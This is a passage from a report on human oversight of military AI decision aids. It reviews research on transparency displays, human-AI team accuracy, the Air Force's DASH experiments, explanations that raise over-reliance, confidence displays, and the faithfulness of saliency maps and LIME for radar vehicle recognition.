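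A single percentage can hide several kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes uncertainty in the data, in how the system interprets them, in its forecast, and in whether the chosen action will work. Here the signal might be an hour old, the software might have mistaken a weather radar for a military one, the battery might move, or the northern route might turn out to be no safer. The right response depends on the kind of uncertainty, so an old signal is a reason to look again, while a doubtful identification should go to an intelligence analyst.

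The committee's clearest numbers on the model come from an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which people worked with a software agent that made recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning to the basic display raised correct use of the agent by 11 percent and correct rejection of its advice by 12 percent. Adding uncertainty as well raised correct use by only 2 percent more but correct rejection by another 14 percent, so the uncertainty information mainly helped people reject bad advice. A review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues also found that transparency reduced the problems people have when they supervise automation without taking part in the work.

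Greater transparency does not always help. In an experiment by Amanda Bond of Soar Technology, people did a simulated fishing task with autonomous systems at three levels of transparency. More transparency overwhelmed them and improved neither their performance nor their awareness of the situation. The National Academies committee cites one study in which uncertainty information raised workload and five in which greater transparency did not. It also notes that displaying a system's confidence can affect how long people take to decide. Because the studies displayed such different information, they are a poor guide to what a screen should include. The case for showing more than Level 1 information is good, but a designer would still have to test each addition.

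A display can also teach people that an AI gives inaccurate suggestions, and when it does so. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), an experiment on landing decisions, treats these as separate kinds of knowledge. The operator of the aircraft needs to know when the software makes mistakes. Someone who knows only that it sometimes misreads radar signals may distrust every detour, but someone who knows that it confuses weather radars with military ones near airports can ignore the problem elsewhere.

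### Show it now or explain it later

The National Academies committee distinguishes what this report calls transparency and explainability partly by timing. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the AI is doing. An explanation describes, in retrospect, the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation.

The committee expects people in fast military operations to decide mainly from the display. Explanations would help them later by improving the mental model they bring to the next mission. The aircraft's operator might therefore see the words "avoiding radar" during the flight, then learn in the debriefing which signals the software had weighed and which routes it had rejected. When there is time to study a recommendation before acting on it, both the display and the explanation can affect the decision.

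The division is imprecise, because "avoiding radar" is a reason, and reasons belong to the model's Level 2. The practical difference is length. An operator flying a mission can take in two words, but not an account of the system's entire chain of reasoning, which some researchers call a soliloquy.

Specialists also disagree about whether busy operators can use even a real-time display. Some think operators will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI's performance during a mission, so they should learn about it in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. Others reply that this training will go out of date if the system keeps learning, which makes the live display more important. The committee left the question open. The objection about outdated training is strongest for software that changes in service. If an armed force freezes the software between updates and retrains its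 operators after each one, much of the problem goes away, though operators will still meet situations nobody trained them for.

### Explanations that slow experts down

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested what information people can use while working with a machine. Ad hoc teaming means the partners have not worked together before. In the video game Minecraft, a person built a house from 89 pieces while a software partner gathered materials and crafted some of the parts.

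The partner followed small decision trees that the researchers had written, so its explanations were sure to be faithful. It explained itself in one of three ways:

- It gave no explanation, though the person could always see the partner's view of the game.
- It displayed a short phrase with its current choice.
- It displayed the whole decision tree, with the active branch highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each version. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted them with questions. Neither explanation helped people report what was going on, presumably because they could already see it. Both helped them understand how the partner made its choices, and the tree also helped them predict its next actions.

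The tree lost its advantage in the second experiment, in which 30 people had to build the house with the partner as fast as they could. The researchers divided them by how quickly they had built the house alone. The 13 slower builders finished sooner with the short phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. The 17 faster builders took longer when they had explanations. They also did worse when the display included the partner's guess about what they were doing than when it covered only the partner's own choices.

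Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already knew roughly what to expect from a helpful partner, so reading about it took more time than it saved. That is plausible, but the sample was small, everyone in it was between 18 and 23, and the researchers split participants into experts and novices after seeing two clusters in the building times. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

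An experienced pilot flying an unfamiliar drone is an expert at the task but a novice with the machine. The experiment suggests such a pilot may do well with little explanation while the drone behaves sensibly. It did not test what happens when a partner behaves strangely, which is when the pilot would most want an explanation.

People's opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. Minecraft players rated the partner with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, although the tree did not speed up either group. *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite preference. Participants connected cables in a simulated computer network while an AI agent configured the devices, and they rated the agent that explained less as more trustworthy and more competent. In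 later design sessions, twelve of the participants worked out what an AI teammate should explain, which depended on who needed to know what, and when.

### Do teams outperform their members?

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 to see whether people and AI do better together. Their measure was Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation

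A *g* of 0.5 means the team did better by half the usual spread in scores. The team can be compared with people working alone or, as a harder test, with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Researchers call it synergy when a team beats the better of the two.

In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated the review with experiments on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of the agents' work.

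| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two reviews share almost no studies, but both found that AI usually helps people and that the team usually does worse than its better member would have done alone. The update suggests that better AI has not solved this problem, although only 171 of its results included a test of the AI alone. The 2024 review had given some reason to hope for improvement because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, it found no overall gain or loss when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

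*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) takes an example from the 2024 review in which people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. If the AI's answer is the starting point, the arithmetic is simple:

team accuracy = AI accuracy + errors the person corrects − right answers the person overrules

For every 100 cases, people overruled four more of the machine's right answers than its wrong ones. They improved the results only if they could tell which answers to doubt. The next section covers whether explanations help them do that.

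According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 review found that human-AI teams did better than their better member by 0.46 when that was the person, and worse by 0.54 when it was the AI. This result is uncomfortable for armed forces that plan to keep a person in charge as AI improves, because the better the AI becomes, the more often that person's corrections may be mistakes.

The right comparison depends on the decision. If a commander must approve every strike, the AI working alone is not an option, so the team only has to outperform people working without AI, which it usually does. The harder comparison, with the AI alone, matters when an armed force decides how freely operators should overrule a machine on a routine task, such as sorting images. Even then, average accuracy doesn't capture some reasons to involve a person, including responsibility for the decision and the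 chance of stopping a rare disaster.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI got better results when they divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. The experiments differed in many other ways, so neither finding shows cause and effect. Still, the first finding fits the idea of a team better than it fits an arrangement in which a machine answers and a person approves.

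### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has been running tests called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

In the first experiment, in 2025, the battle managers played a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. The Air Force said that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. Some of that speedup may have come from practice, because the battle managers had just played a similar scenario.

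The second experiment was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software gave recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people did, and was about as accurate. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

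Both accounts could be accurate if many of the human plans were also bad, and the third experiment suggests this is possible. In it, people and tools planned complete courses of action, such as getting a bomber to its target with refuelling and other support. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the tools took less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. People took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable.

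These impressive figures are easy to misread because they compare the best of several tools (97 percent) with people in general (48 percent). Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not usually cover such a scenario. The simulation could not fully include weather, which had been a source of errors in the previous experiment, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand.

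More importantly, the published comparison of machine and human plans shows that the best tool planned better than people did, but not that people and the tool together planned better than the tool alone. To show that, the Air Force would have to report how often battle managers rejected the tool's few bad plans and how often they rejected good ones.

The second experiment also shows how hard it could become to check a machine's solutions. Programs from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent five seconds on each solution would need 25 minutes for a single problem, longer than people had taken to write three plans themselves. The software would have to select a few options, and the battle manager would need to see how it had ranked them and what it had left out.

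Trust grew during the third experiment. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she had been sceptical at first, and that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions", which made them a good starting point. Using the plans this way is sensible when the tool does only part of the job. However, this is only one officer's account in an official press article, and growing trust is good only if the tool's performance justifies it.

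The Air Force has continued the series in 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a follow-on experiment in which crews used several of the tools together. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a Space Force officer led a mixed crew in a later experiment, and that researchers collected data on workload. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the service thinks it will need new doctrine, training and permissions, as well as better displays, to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents.

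### The trouble with "teammate"

Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because people will expect a colleague's understanding from a tool. The objection also applies to trust, because an operator who hears the word may rely on software as if it shared the danger and answered for mistakes, as a human teammate does.

Research on trust gives the objection some support. The National Academies committee draws on a model by Lee and See in which people decide whether to trust something partly by analogy. They may therefore trust a system that talks like a pilot as they would trust a pilot, whatever its explanations contain. The Minecraft players felt closer to a partner that explained itself, even those who worked more slowly with it. A designer could therefore make a machine seem like a good teammate without making it better at teamwork.

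The best defense of calling a machine a teammate is that calling it a tool also misleads people. Hepworth and colleagues argue that as machines do more by themselves, the person's role shifts from controlling them to commanding them, and that rules built around close control assume machines with little autonomy. Unlike someone using a hammer, the operator of the uncrewed aircraft has to ask what it will do next. The team metaphor draws engineers' attention to coordination. Others would call the person a handler, as with a working dog.

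The teammate metaphor is more useful to designers than to operators. Engineers who think of an aircraft as a teammate may remember to show the operator where it is going and why. The operator is better off with a plain list of what the aircraft does well, when it fails and how to take back control.

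## Do explanations help people catch a machine's errors?

Someone who oversees a machine has to accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. An explanation can change either habit, so it isn't enough to ask whether people follow the machine more often after reading one. For a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether or not a vehicle is a rocket launcher, the result depends on three quantities:

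team accuracy = a·r₁ + (1 − a)(1 − r₀)

Here *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r₁* is the share of its right advice that the person accepts, and *r₀* is the share of its wrong advice that the person accepts. The first part of the sum covers right advice that the person accepts. The second covers wrong advice that the person rejects, which leads to the right answer when there are only two possible answers.

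Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and an analyst accepts 95 percent of its right advice and 80 percent of its wrong advice. The team scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875, a little worse than the AI alone. An explanation could raise that score by making the analyst readier to accept everything, or by helping the analyst tell right advice from wrong. Per 1,000 cases, the results might look like this:

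| | r₁ | r₀ | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 45 | 80 | 0.875 |
| Explanation that only raises acceptance | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9 | 90 | 0.901 |
| Explanation that helps tell right from wrong | 0.97 | 0.50 | 27 | 50 | 0.923 |

An explanation that only raises acceptance of the machine's advice increases accuracy by 2.6 points, but it also leads the analyst to accept ten more of the machine's errors. If accepting wrong advice means a strike on a water tanker, while rejecting right advice means a second look at a launcher, the team has become more dangerous despite its higher accuracy.

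With the figures in the table, extra acceptance raises the score only if the AI is right more than about 71 percent of the time. Experimenters often choose cases so that the AI is wrong 40 or 50 percent of the time, because otherwise they would see too few errors to study. Their overall scores are therefore a poor guide to how people would do with a more accurate AI. The two acceptance rates are a better guide, although people may check a machine less if they rarely see it fail.

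### The first experiments

Many early studies reported that people did better with an AI that explained its recommendations. According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020), most of those studies paired people with an AI much more accurate than they were, so anything that made people defer to it more would improve their results. Bansal and colleagues chose cases where people and the AI were about equally accurate, and found that explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations, including wrong ones.

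One of their tasks used questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the results with a method that distinguishes between relying on the AI too much or too little overall and failing to tell its good advice from its bad. People lost little by relying the wrong amount, so the paper suggests designing explanations to help people tell when the AI will succeed and when it will fail.

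Explanations did help in some early work, when they made checking easier. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a reading test in which people could check the AI by doing the reading themselves or by examining its summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the AI's answer without doing either. The researcher Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. Experiments with mazes supported this, as people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check.

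### When a language model writes the explanation

Most early explanations were highlighted words, charts or heat maps. A language model can instead write a fluent paragraph supporting any answer, which is easier to read and perhaps more persuasive.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether it matters how persuasive a written explanation is. Marusich works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the 320 participants were members of the public recruited online. Each participant read tables of facts about people and judged either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, predicted each answer and was right about 70 percent of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, while the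 others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Everyone made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each.

The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but people who read the neutral explanation followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis and is weaker evidence than the main result.

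The researchers expected the most persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy the most, but accuracy did not fall as they predicted. Reliance tapered off in the extreme group, possibly because readers found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Those readers also took much longer to decide, even though timing began only once the whole explanation was on the screen. A bad explanation could therefore slow an operator down even if it didn't mislead them.

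The task probably limited what any explanation could do. Participants could already see every fact the AI used, and a student's study hours and absences don't settle whether the student passed. The explanatory paragraph added an argument but no evidence, so even a careful reader had little chance of finding a mistake in it. Many intelligence judgements, such as estimates of what an enemy commander intends, pose the same problem.

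*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied people doing a real job, deciding which of 48 entries to a health equity competition should go forward. The researchers, from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington, worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Press reports describe 228 experienced evaluators, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute counts 72 experts and 156 non-experts. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

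A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Evaluators with AI advice were 19 percent more likely to agree with the model than those without it, especially when it recommended rejection. They also made better decisions, whether or not the advice came with a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the advice but did not improve their decisions further.

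A 2026 revision was less favourable. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. People who read the rationales accepted more of the model's wrong rejections and made fewer "productive overrides", meaning correct refusals of bad advice. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the revision, reports that agreement with the model was roughly 75 percent in both groups that saw its advice and 54 percent among people who didn't. If those figures are right, the rationales did harm mainly by changing which recommendations people followed, since they hardly changed the overall rate of agreement.

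A wrongful rejection in this experiment means that an evaluator turned down an entry that a panel of four experts would have advanced. The panel may have been wrong about some entries, and nobody yet knows which would have succeeded. Still, the lopsided effect is worrying for any screening job. An entry that wrongly goes forward will be checked again, but few people will recheck one that a colleague has rejected for a well-written reason, or a vehicle that an analyst has dismissed as harmless.

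### Experts and beginners

Knowledge of the subject gives people some protection against a machine's errors. In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published an experiment in which members of the public and primary care doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. They saw an AI's diagnosis either alone or with support such as a language model's explanation or pictures of similar cases.

*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that when the AI was right, written explanations raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 percent, more than the other kinds of help did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with an explanation and by 14.6 percent with the diagnosis alone. In the formula's terms, the explanations raised both *r₁* and *r₀*. They also tended to make people more confident in wrong answers.

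The doctors were much harder to mislead. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that their accuracy improved by 25.8 percent with the AI's diagnosis alone and by 17.7 percent when an explanation was added. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the explanations did not help them diagnose. With explanations, though, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better.

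Expertise may not protect everyone who has it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), another dermatology experiment, found both effects in its title among physicians. Expertise is also narrow, so an analyst with ten years' experience of satellite photographs might immediately see that an explanation misdescribes a photograph, but accept an equally poor explanation of a radar image.

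### A case where explanations worked

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit. They gave 80 people ten LSAT logic questions each, with answers from an AI that was right on six. One of the four groups saw only the AI's answers. Each of the other three also saw either an explanation written by the AI, an explanation written by an expert, or the AI's estimated probability for each option.

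LSAT questions have more than two options, so someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. The researchers therefore counted an AI error as corrected only if the person picked the right answer.

| What people saw | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
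| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who read the AI's explanations scored higher than the AI's own 60 percent. They beat people who saw the answer alone by 24 points, about 16 from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. They still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

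The explanations probably helped because a reader can check a logical argument. The question contains everything needed to answer it, and an explanation of a wrong answer has to include a bad step. Readers can't check a student's exam result or the promise of a health project that way. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' materials, so the wording matters as well as the type of question. With only 20 people in each group, the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

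The benefit disappeared when Cohen and colleagues gave a hundred people visual puzzles, in which they had to work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. The AI was again right 60 percent of the time. People who worked alone got 24.6 percent right, and the groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities made no significant difference. People with written explanations corrected 16.2 percent of the AI's errors. It is hard to check a written explanation against a pattern of shapes, and someone who can do it has nearly solved the puzzle.

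DARPA's program found explanations most useful when the AI was wrong, which seems to conflict with much of the newer evidence. The logic questions suggest how both could be true. An explanation can expose an error if it contains something the reader can test, and otherwise it mainly makes the answer more convincing.

### Why people stop checking

Checking a machine's answers takes mental effort, which people prefer to avoid. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an analysis of more than 100 studies that found this preference across a wide range of tasks. Checking also turns up fewer errors as machines improve. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches any error present. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, a person finds an error about every ten minutes. At 99 percent, finding one takes 100 minutes on average, and most of that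 work will seem pointless to the person doing it.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how organisations can motivate people to oversee AI. They conclude that doing so may become harder and more expensive as AI grows more reliable, because the remaining failures are rare and unpredictable but can be very damaging. A long explanation makes this problem worse if reading it takes longer than looking at the evidence.

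Persuasion, by contrast, can affect people who do read the explanation. In the health competition, evaluators were more likely to agree with the model when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. These qualities are reasonable signs of a good argument from a person, who would usually find it harder to build a coherent case for a bad conclusion, but a language model can do so easily. Members of the public in the skin-disease experiment found vague or generic explanations more convincing, perhaps because such explanations contain little that a beginner could recognise as wrong.

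People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answer. About half also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI's estimate up or down. The AI was originally 98 percent accurate, so the researchers altered some of the data it received until it was right only half the time.

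On average, each person changed one right answer to the AI's wrong one and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones. The advice therefore left each person with about 0.4 fewer right answers over twelve cars.

A survey afterwards suggested that feeling able to follow the AI's reasoning had two opposing effects. People who felt this way were less likely to abandon a right answer, once the researchers had controlled for their other attitudes (an effect of −0.26). But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning more right answers (effects of 0.21 and 0.22). The effects add up to +0.17, so feeling able to follow the AI's reasoning was associated with abandoning slightly more right answers overall.

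The idea is plausible, particularly the part about responsibility, since people who think the machine will be held responsible for a mistake have less reason to look for one. But the evidence is thin. The experiment randomized who saw explanations but not who felt informed, and people who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify themselves. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making bad switches was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The experiment gives a reason to be careful with explanations but does not show that they made people's decisions worse.

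### Confidence displays

A confidence display can show people which cases to check without giving them an argument to read. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 100 cases, and eight of them are among the 15 cases in which it reports low confidence. An analyst who checks those 15 carefully can catch most of the errors without checking the other 85 as closely.

A display that directs analysts to low-confidence cases helps them catch errors only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. If the AI assigns high confidence to its errors, as the classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon did, the display will steer analysts away from them. Before fielding such a display, testers would need to check how many errors fall among the low-confidence cases, preferably in the weather and terrain where operators will use the system.

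Experiments on confidence displays have had mixed results. On Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 percent of the AI's errors, more than twice the rate of people who read explanations. The differences among the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Those two groups also saw answers from different AI models, so one model's errors may have been easier to spot. On the logic questions, probabilities did not improve accuracy. In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Marusich and other colleagues found that information about uncertainty improved people's decisions.

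Cohen and colleagues also calculated the score on the puzzles if software had used the probabilities instead of showing them to people. Their rule was to accept the AI's answer when its first choice was much more probable than its second, and otherwise keep the person's answer. This scored 69.5 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles. Still, the result suggests that people made poor use of good information, and that deciding in advance which cases need a person could work better than showing people a probability every time.

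Warnings take little effort to add. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave people logic questions and a language model's advice that was wrong half the time. With the advice, people got 46.1 percent right. They would have got 62.1 percent right if they had followed the model whenever only it was right and kept their own answer whenever only that was right. The study also tested remedies, including a standing disclaimer and highlighting the uncertain parts of the advice. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary, the disclaimer tended to help people rely on the model more appropriately, while other remedies reduced over-reliance but slowed people down. When people estimated quantities instead, most of those who saw the disclaimer or the highlighting still favoured the model's figure.

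### Answering first

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. They can then compare the advice with their own answer, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Zana Buçinca, then at Harvard, tested designs of this kind, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. These designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

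People who answer a question on their own first can still be influenced by an AI's answer and explanation. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then showed them the AI's answer, and then its explanation. Participants could revise their answers after each. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation, even though they were no more likely to be right.

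When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, each extra point of confidence in that answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42 percent. Confident people are therefore more likely to keep a first answer whether it is right or wrong, and confidence could turn automation bias into algorithm aversion in those who are mistaken. Matschak and colleagues recommend recording a first judgement as a safeguard, but their participants had done so for every car and still gave up right answers.

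Recording people's judgements before and after they see the software's advice would also let an armed force count how often they changed a right judgement to a wrong one. Final decisions alone can't show this, because a person who agrees with the software may have checked its answer or simply accepted it.

### Evidence that people can check

The logic questions suggest that explanations are more promising when they give the user something to test. If a targeting system decides that a vehicle is probably a launcher, it could show the image beside a photograph of a real launcher, mark the supposed tube, and include an image of the same spot a day earlier, rather than write a paragraph defending its conclusion. An analyst could compare those pictures in a few seconds and might notice that the tube is a fallen tree.

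Giving users more evidence does not always help them. In the skin-disease experiment, when the AI was right, pictures of similar cases improved the public's accuracy less than written explanations did. Comparing two rashes takes medical skill, so a picture that lets a dermatologist check a diagnosis may be of little use to a beginner. Designers have to ask whether their users can judge the evidence, and whether doing so takes less effort than the original task.

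If the machine displays only the evidence for its answer, an analyst can confirm every item and still reach the wrong conclusion. According to Okoone, Lane and colleagues propose giving reasons both for and against a recommendation. In a targeting cell, that could mean showing the patrol report about a water tanker next to the image that looks like a launcher.

None of these methods helps people find launchers that the software never flagged. To find those, someone has to search part of the footage without the software's help.

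## Do explanations describe what the system actually did?

Checking an explanation against the evidence can show whether its claims about a vehicle are true, but not whether the software relied on them. People tend to find an explanation convincing when it names the features they would have used, but the software may have used something else.

Radar images give a well-studied example. MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles from the late 1990s, is a standard test for vehicle-recognition software, and modern neural networks get about 99 percent right. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, removed the vehicle by blanking out the middle of every image, then trained and tested a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.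 The training and test images share background patterns, so a network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it.

Networks given only the vehicle scored 98.5 percent, so a network given the whole image could do well by using either the vehicle or the field. If it labels an image as a BMP-2, a tracked infantry fighting vehicle, an analyst would want to know which it used.

### A heat map over the image

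To make the simplest kind of heat map, software calculates how much the score for "BMP-2" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels that matter most:

importance of pixel *i* = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Here *S* is the network's BMP-2 score and *xᵢ* is the brightness of the pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does a similar calculation on features from a late stage of the network and produces a coarser map.

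A saliency map shows which parts of an image the network's output was sensitive to, but not which features the network used there. A bright patch over the turret looks the same whether the network used the turret's shape or just its strong radar reflection. The map also doesn't show how the network combined information from different regions.

Even so, heat maps have helped to expose the background problem. Shaya cites work by Heiligers and Huizing, who used Grad-CAM on a classifier that was 97.6 percent accurate and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicles. *PAHD* (2024) gives an example in which a classifier labelled a BTR-70, a wheeled troop carrier, as a BMP-2 with high confidence. The highlighted pixels were scattered across the background, which would be a useful warning to an analyst who knew what that meant.

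One way to test a heat map is to remove what it highlights. If the map highlights the vehicle, blanking out the vehicle should lower the BMP-2 score more than blanking out an equal area elsewhere. But the network wasn't trained on images with blank areas. In an experiment by Belloni and colleagues that Shaya describes, removing the ground cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent, and masking the vehicle cut it to 27 percent. The classifier may have needed both the ground and the vehicle, or the blank areas themselves may have caused the errors. Shaya avoids this problem by training a new network on the blanked images, but that measures how much information the ground contains, not how much of it the original network used.

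*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced another test, in which researchers replace the network's learned numbers with random ones and compare the heat maps from before and after. Randomising the numbers erases what the network learned about vehicles, so a map that reflects that learning should change a great deal, but some did not. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names guided backpropagation among the methods whose maps did not depend on what the model had learned. Such a map can show a vehicle's outline clearly because the outline is in the picture, and an analyst would see much the same outline from a network that had learned nothing.

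*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later softened this verdict, finding that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the test images contained two objects and only one determined the label. The randomisation test is best treated as a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the network changes and still mislead people about which feature mattered.

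### LIME, a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which applies model induction, one of the approaches in DARPA's program, to a single output. For the BMP-2 label, it works like this:

1. The software divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
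3. The classifier gives each copy a probability of being a BMP-2.
4. The software fits a simple formula that predicts those probabilities from which patches are visible.
5. It shows the analyst the few patches that raised the probability most.

The formula is a weighted sum, g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where *zᵢ* is 1 if patch *i* is visible and 0 if it is grey. LIME looks for a short list of weights that keeps this total error small:

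Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here *f(z)* is the classifier's probability for a copy, and *π(z)* is larger for copies that resemble the original image. If the turret gets a weight of 0.4 and a strip of grass gets 0.1, showing the turret adds about 40 percentage points to the BMP-2 probability and showing the grass adds about 10, at least for images close to this one.

Some causes can't be assigned to individual patches of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", which LIME could not explain because the tone belongs to the whole picture. A radar classifier that relied on overall contrast would pose the same problem. LIME also can't represent a classifier that responds to the turret only when the tracks are visible, because it adds up the separate effects of each patch.

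Engineers can partly test whether a LIME explanation is faithful by measuring how closely its formula matches the classifier on the altered copies. A poor match is a good reason to discard the explanation, but a close match shows only that the formula imitates the classifier on partly grey images, which no radar would produce. The explanation also depends on the engineer's choices. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Hepburn, 2019) treats LIME as one of a family of methods with interchangeable parts, and shows that the choice of parts affects what the explainer can do. Two engineers who divided the image differently might give the analyst different reasons for the same label.

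In its early tests, LIME was good at exposing bad classifiers. One classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found a similar fault, a radar classifier's reliance on grass, using a related method called Shapley values, which credit each region of an image with its average effect across many combinations of regions. Both discoveries helped people who had time to examine a classifier and repair its training data, but an operator with one image and one label can do much less with the same information.

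### Reasoning written by a language model

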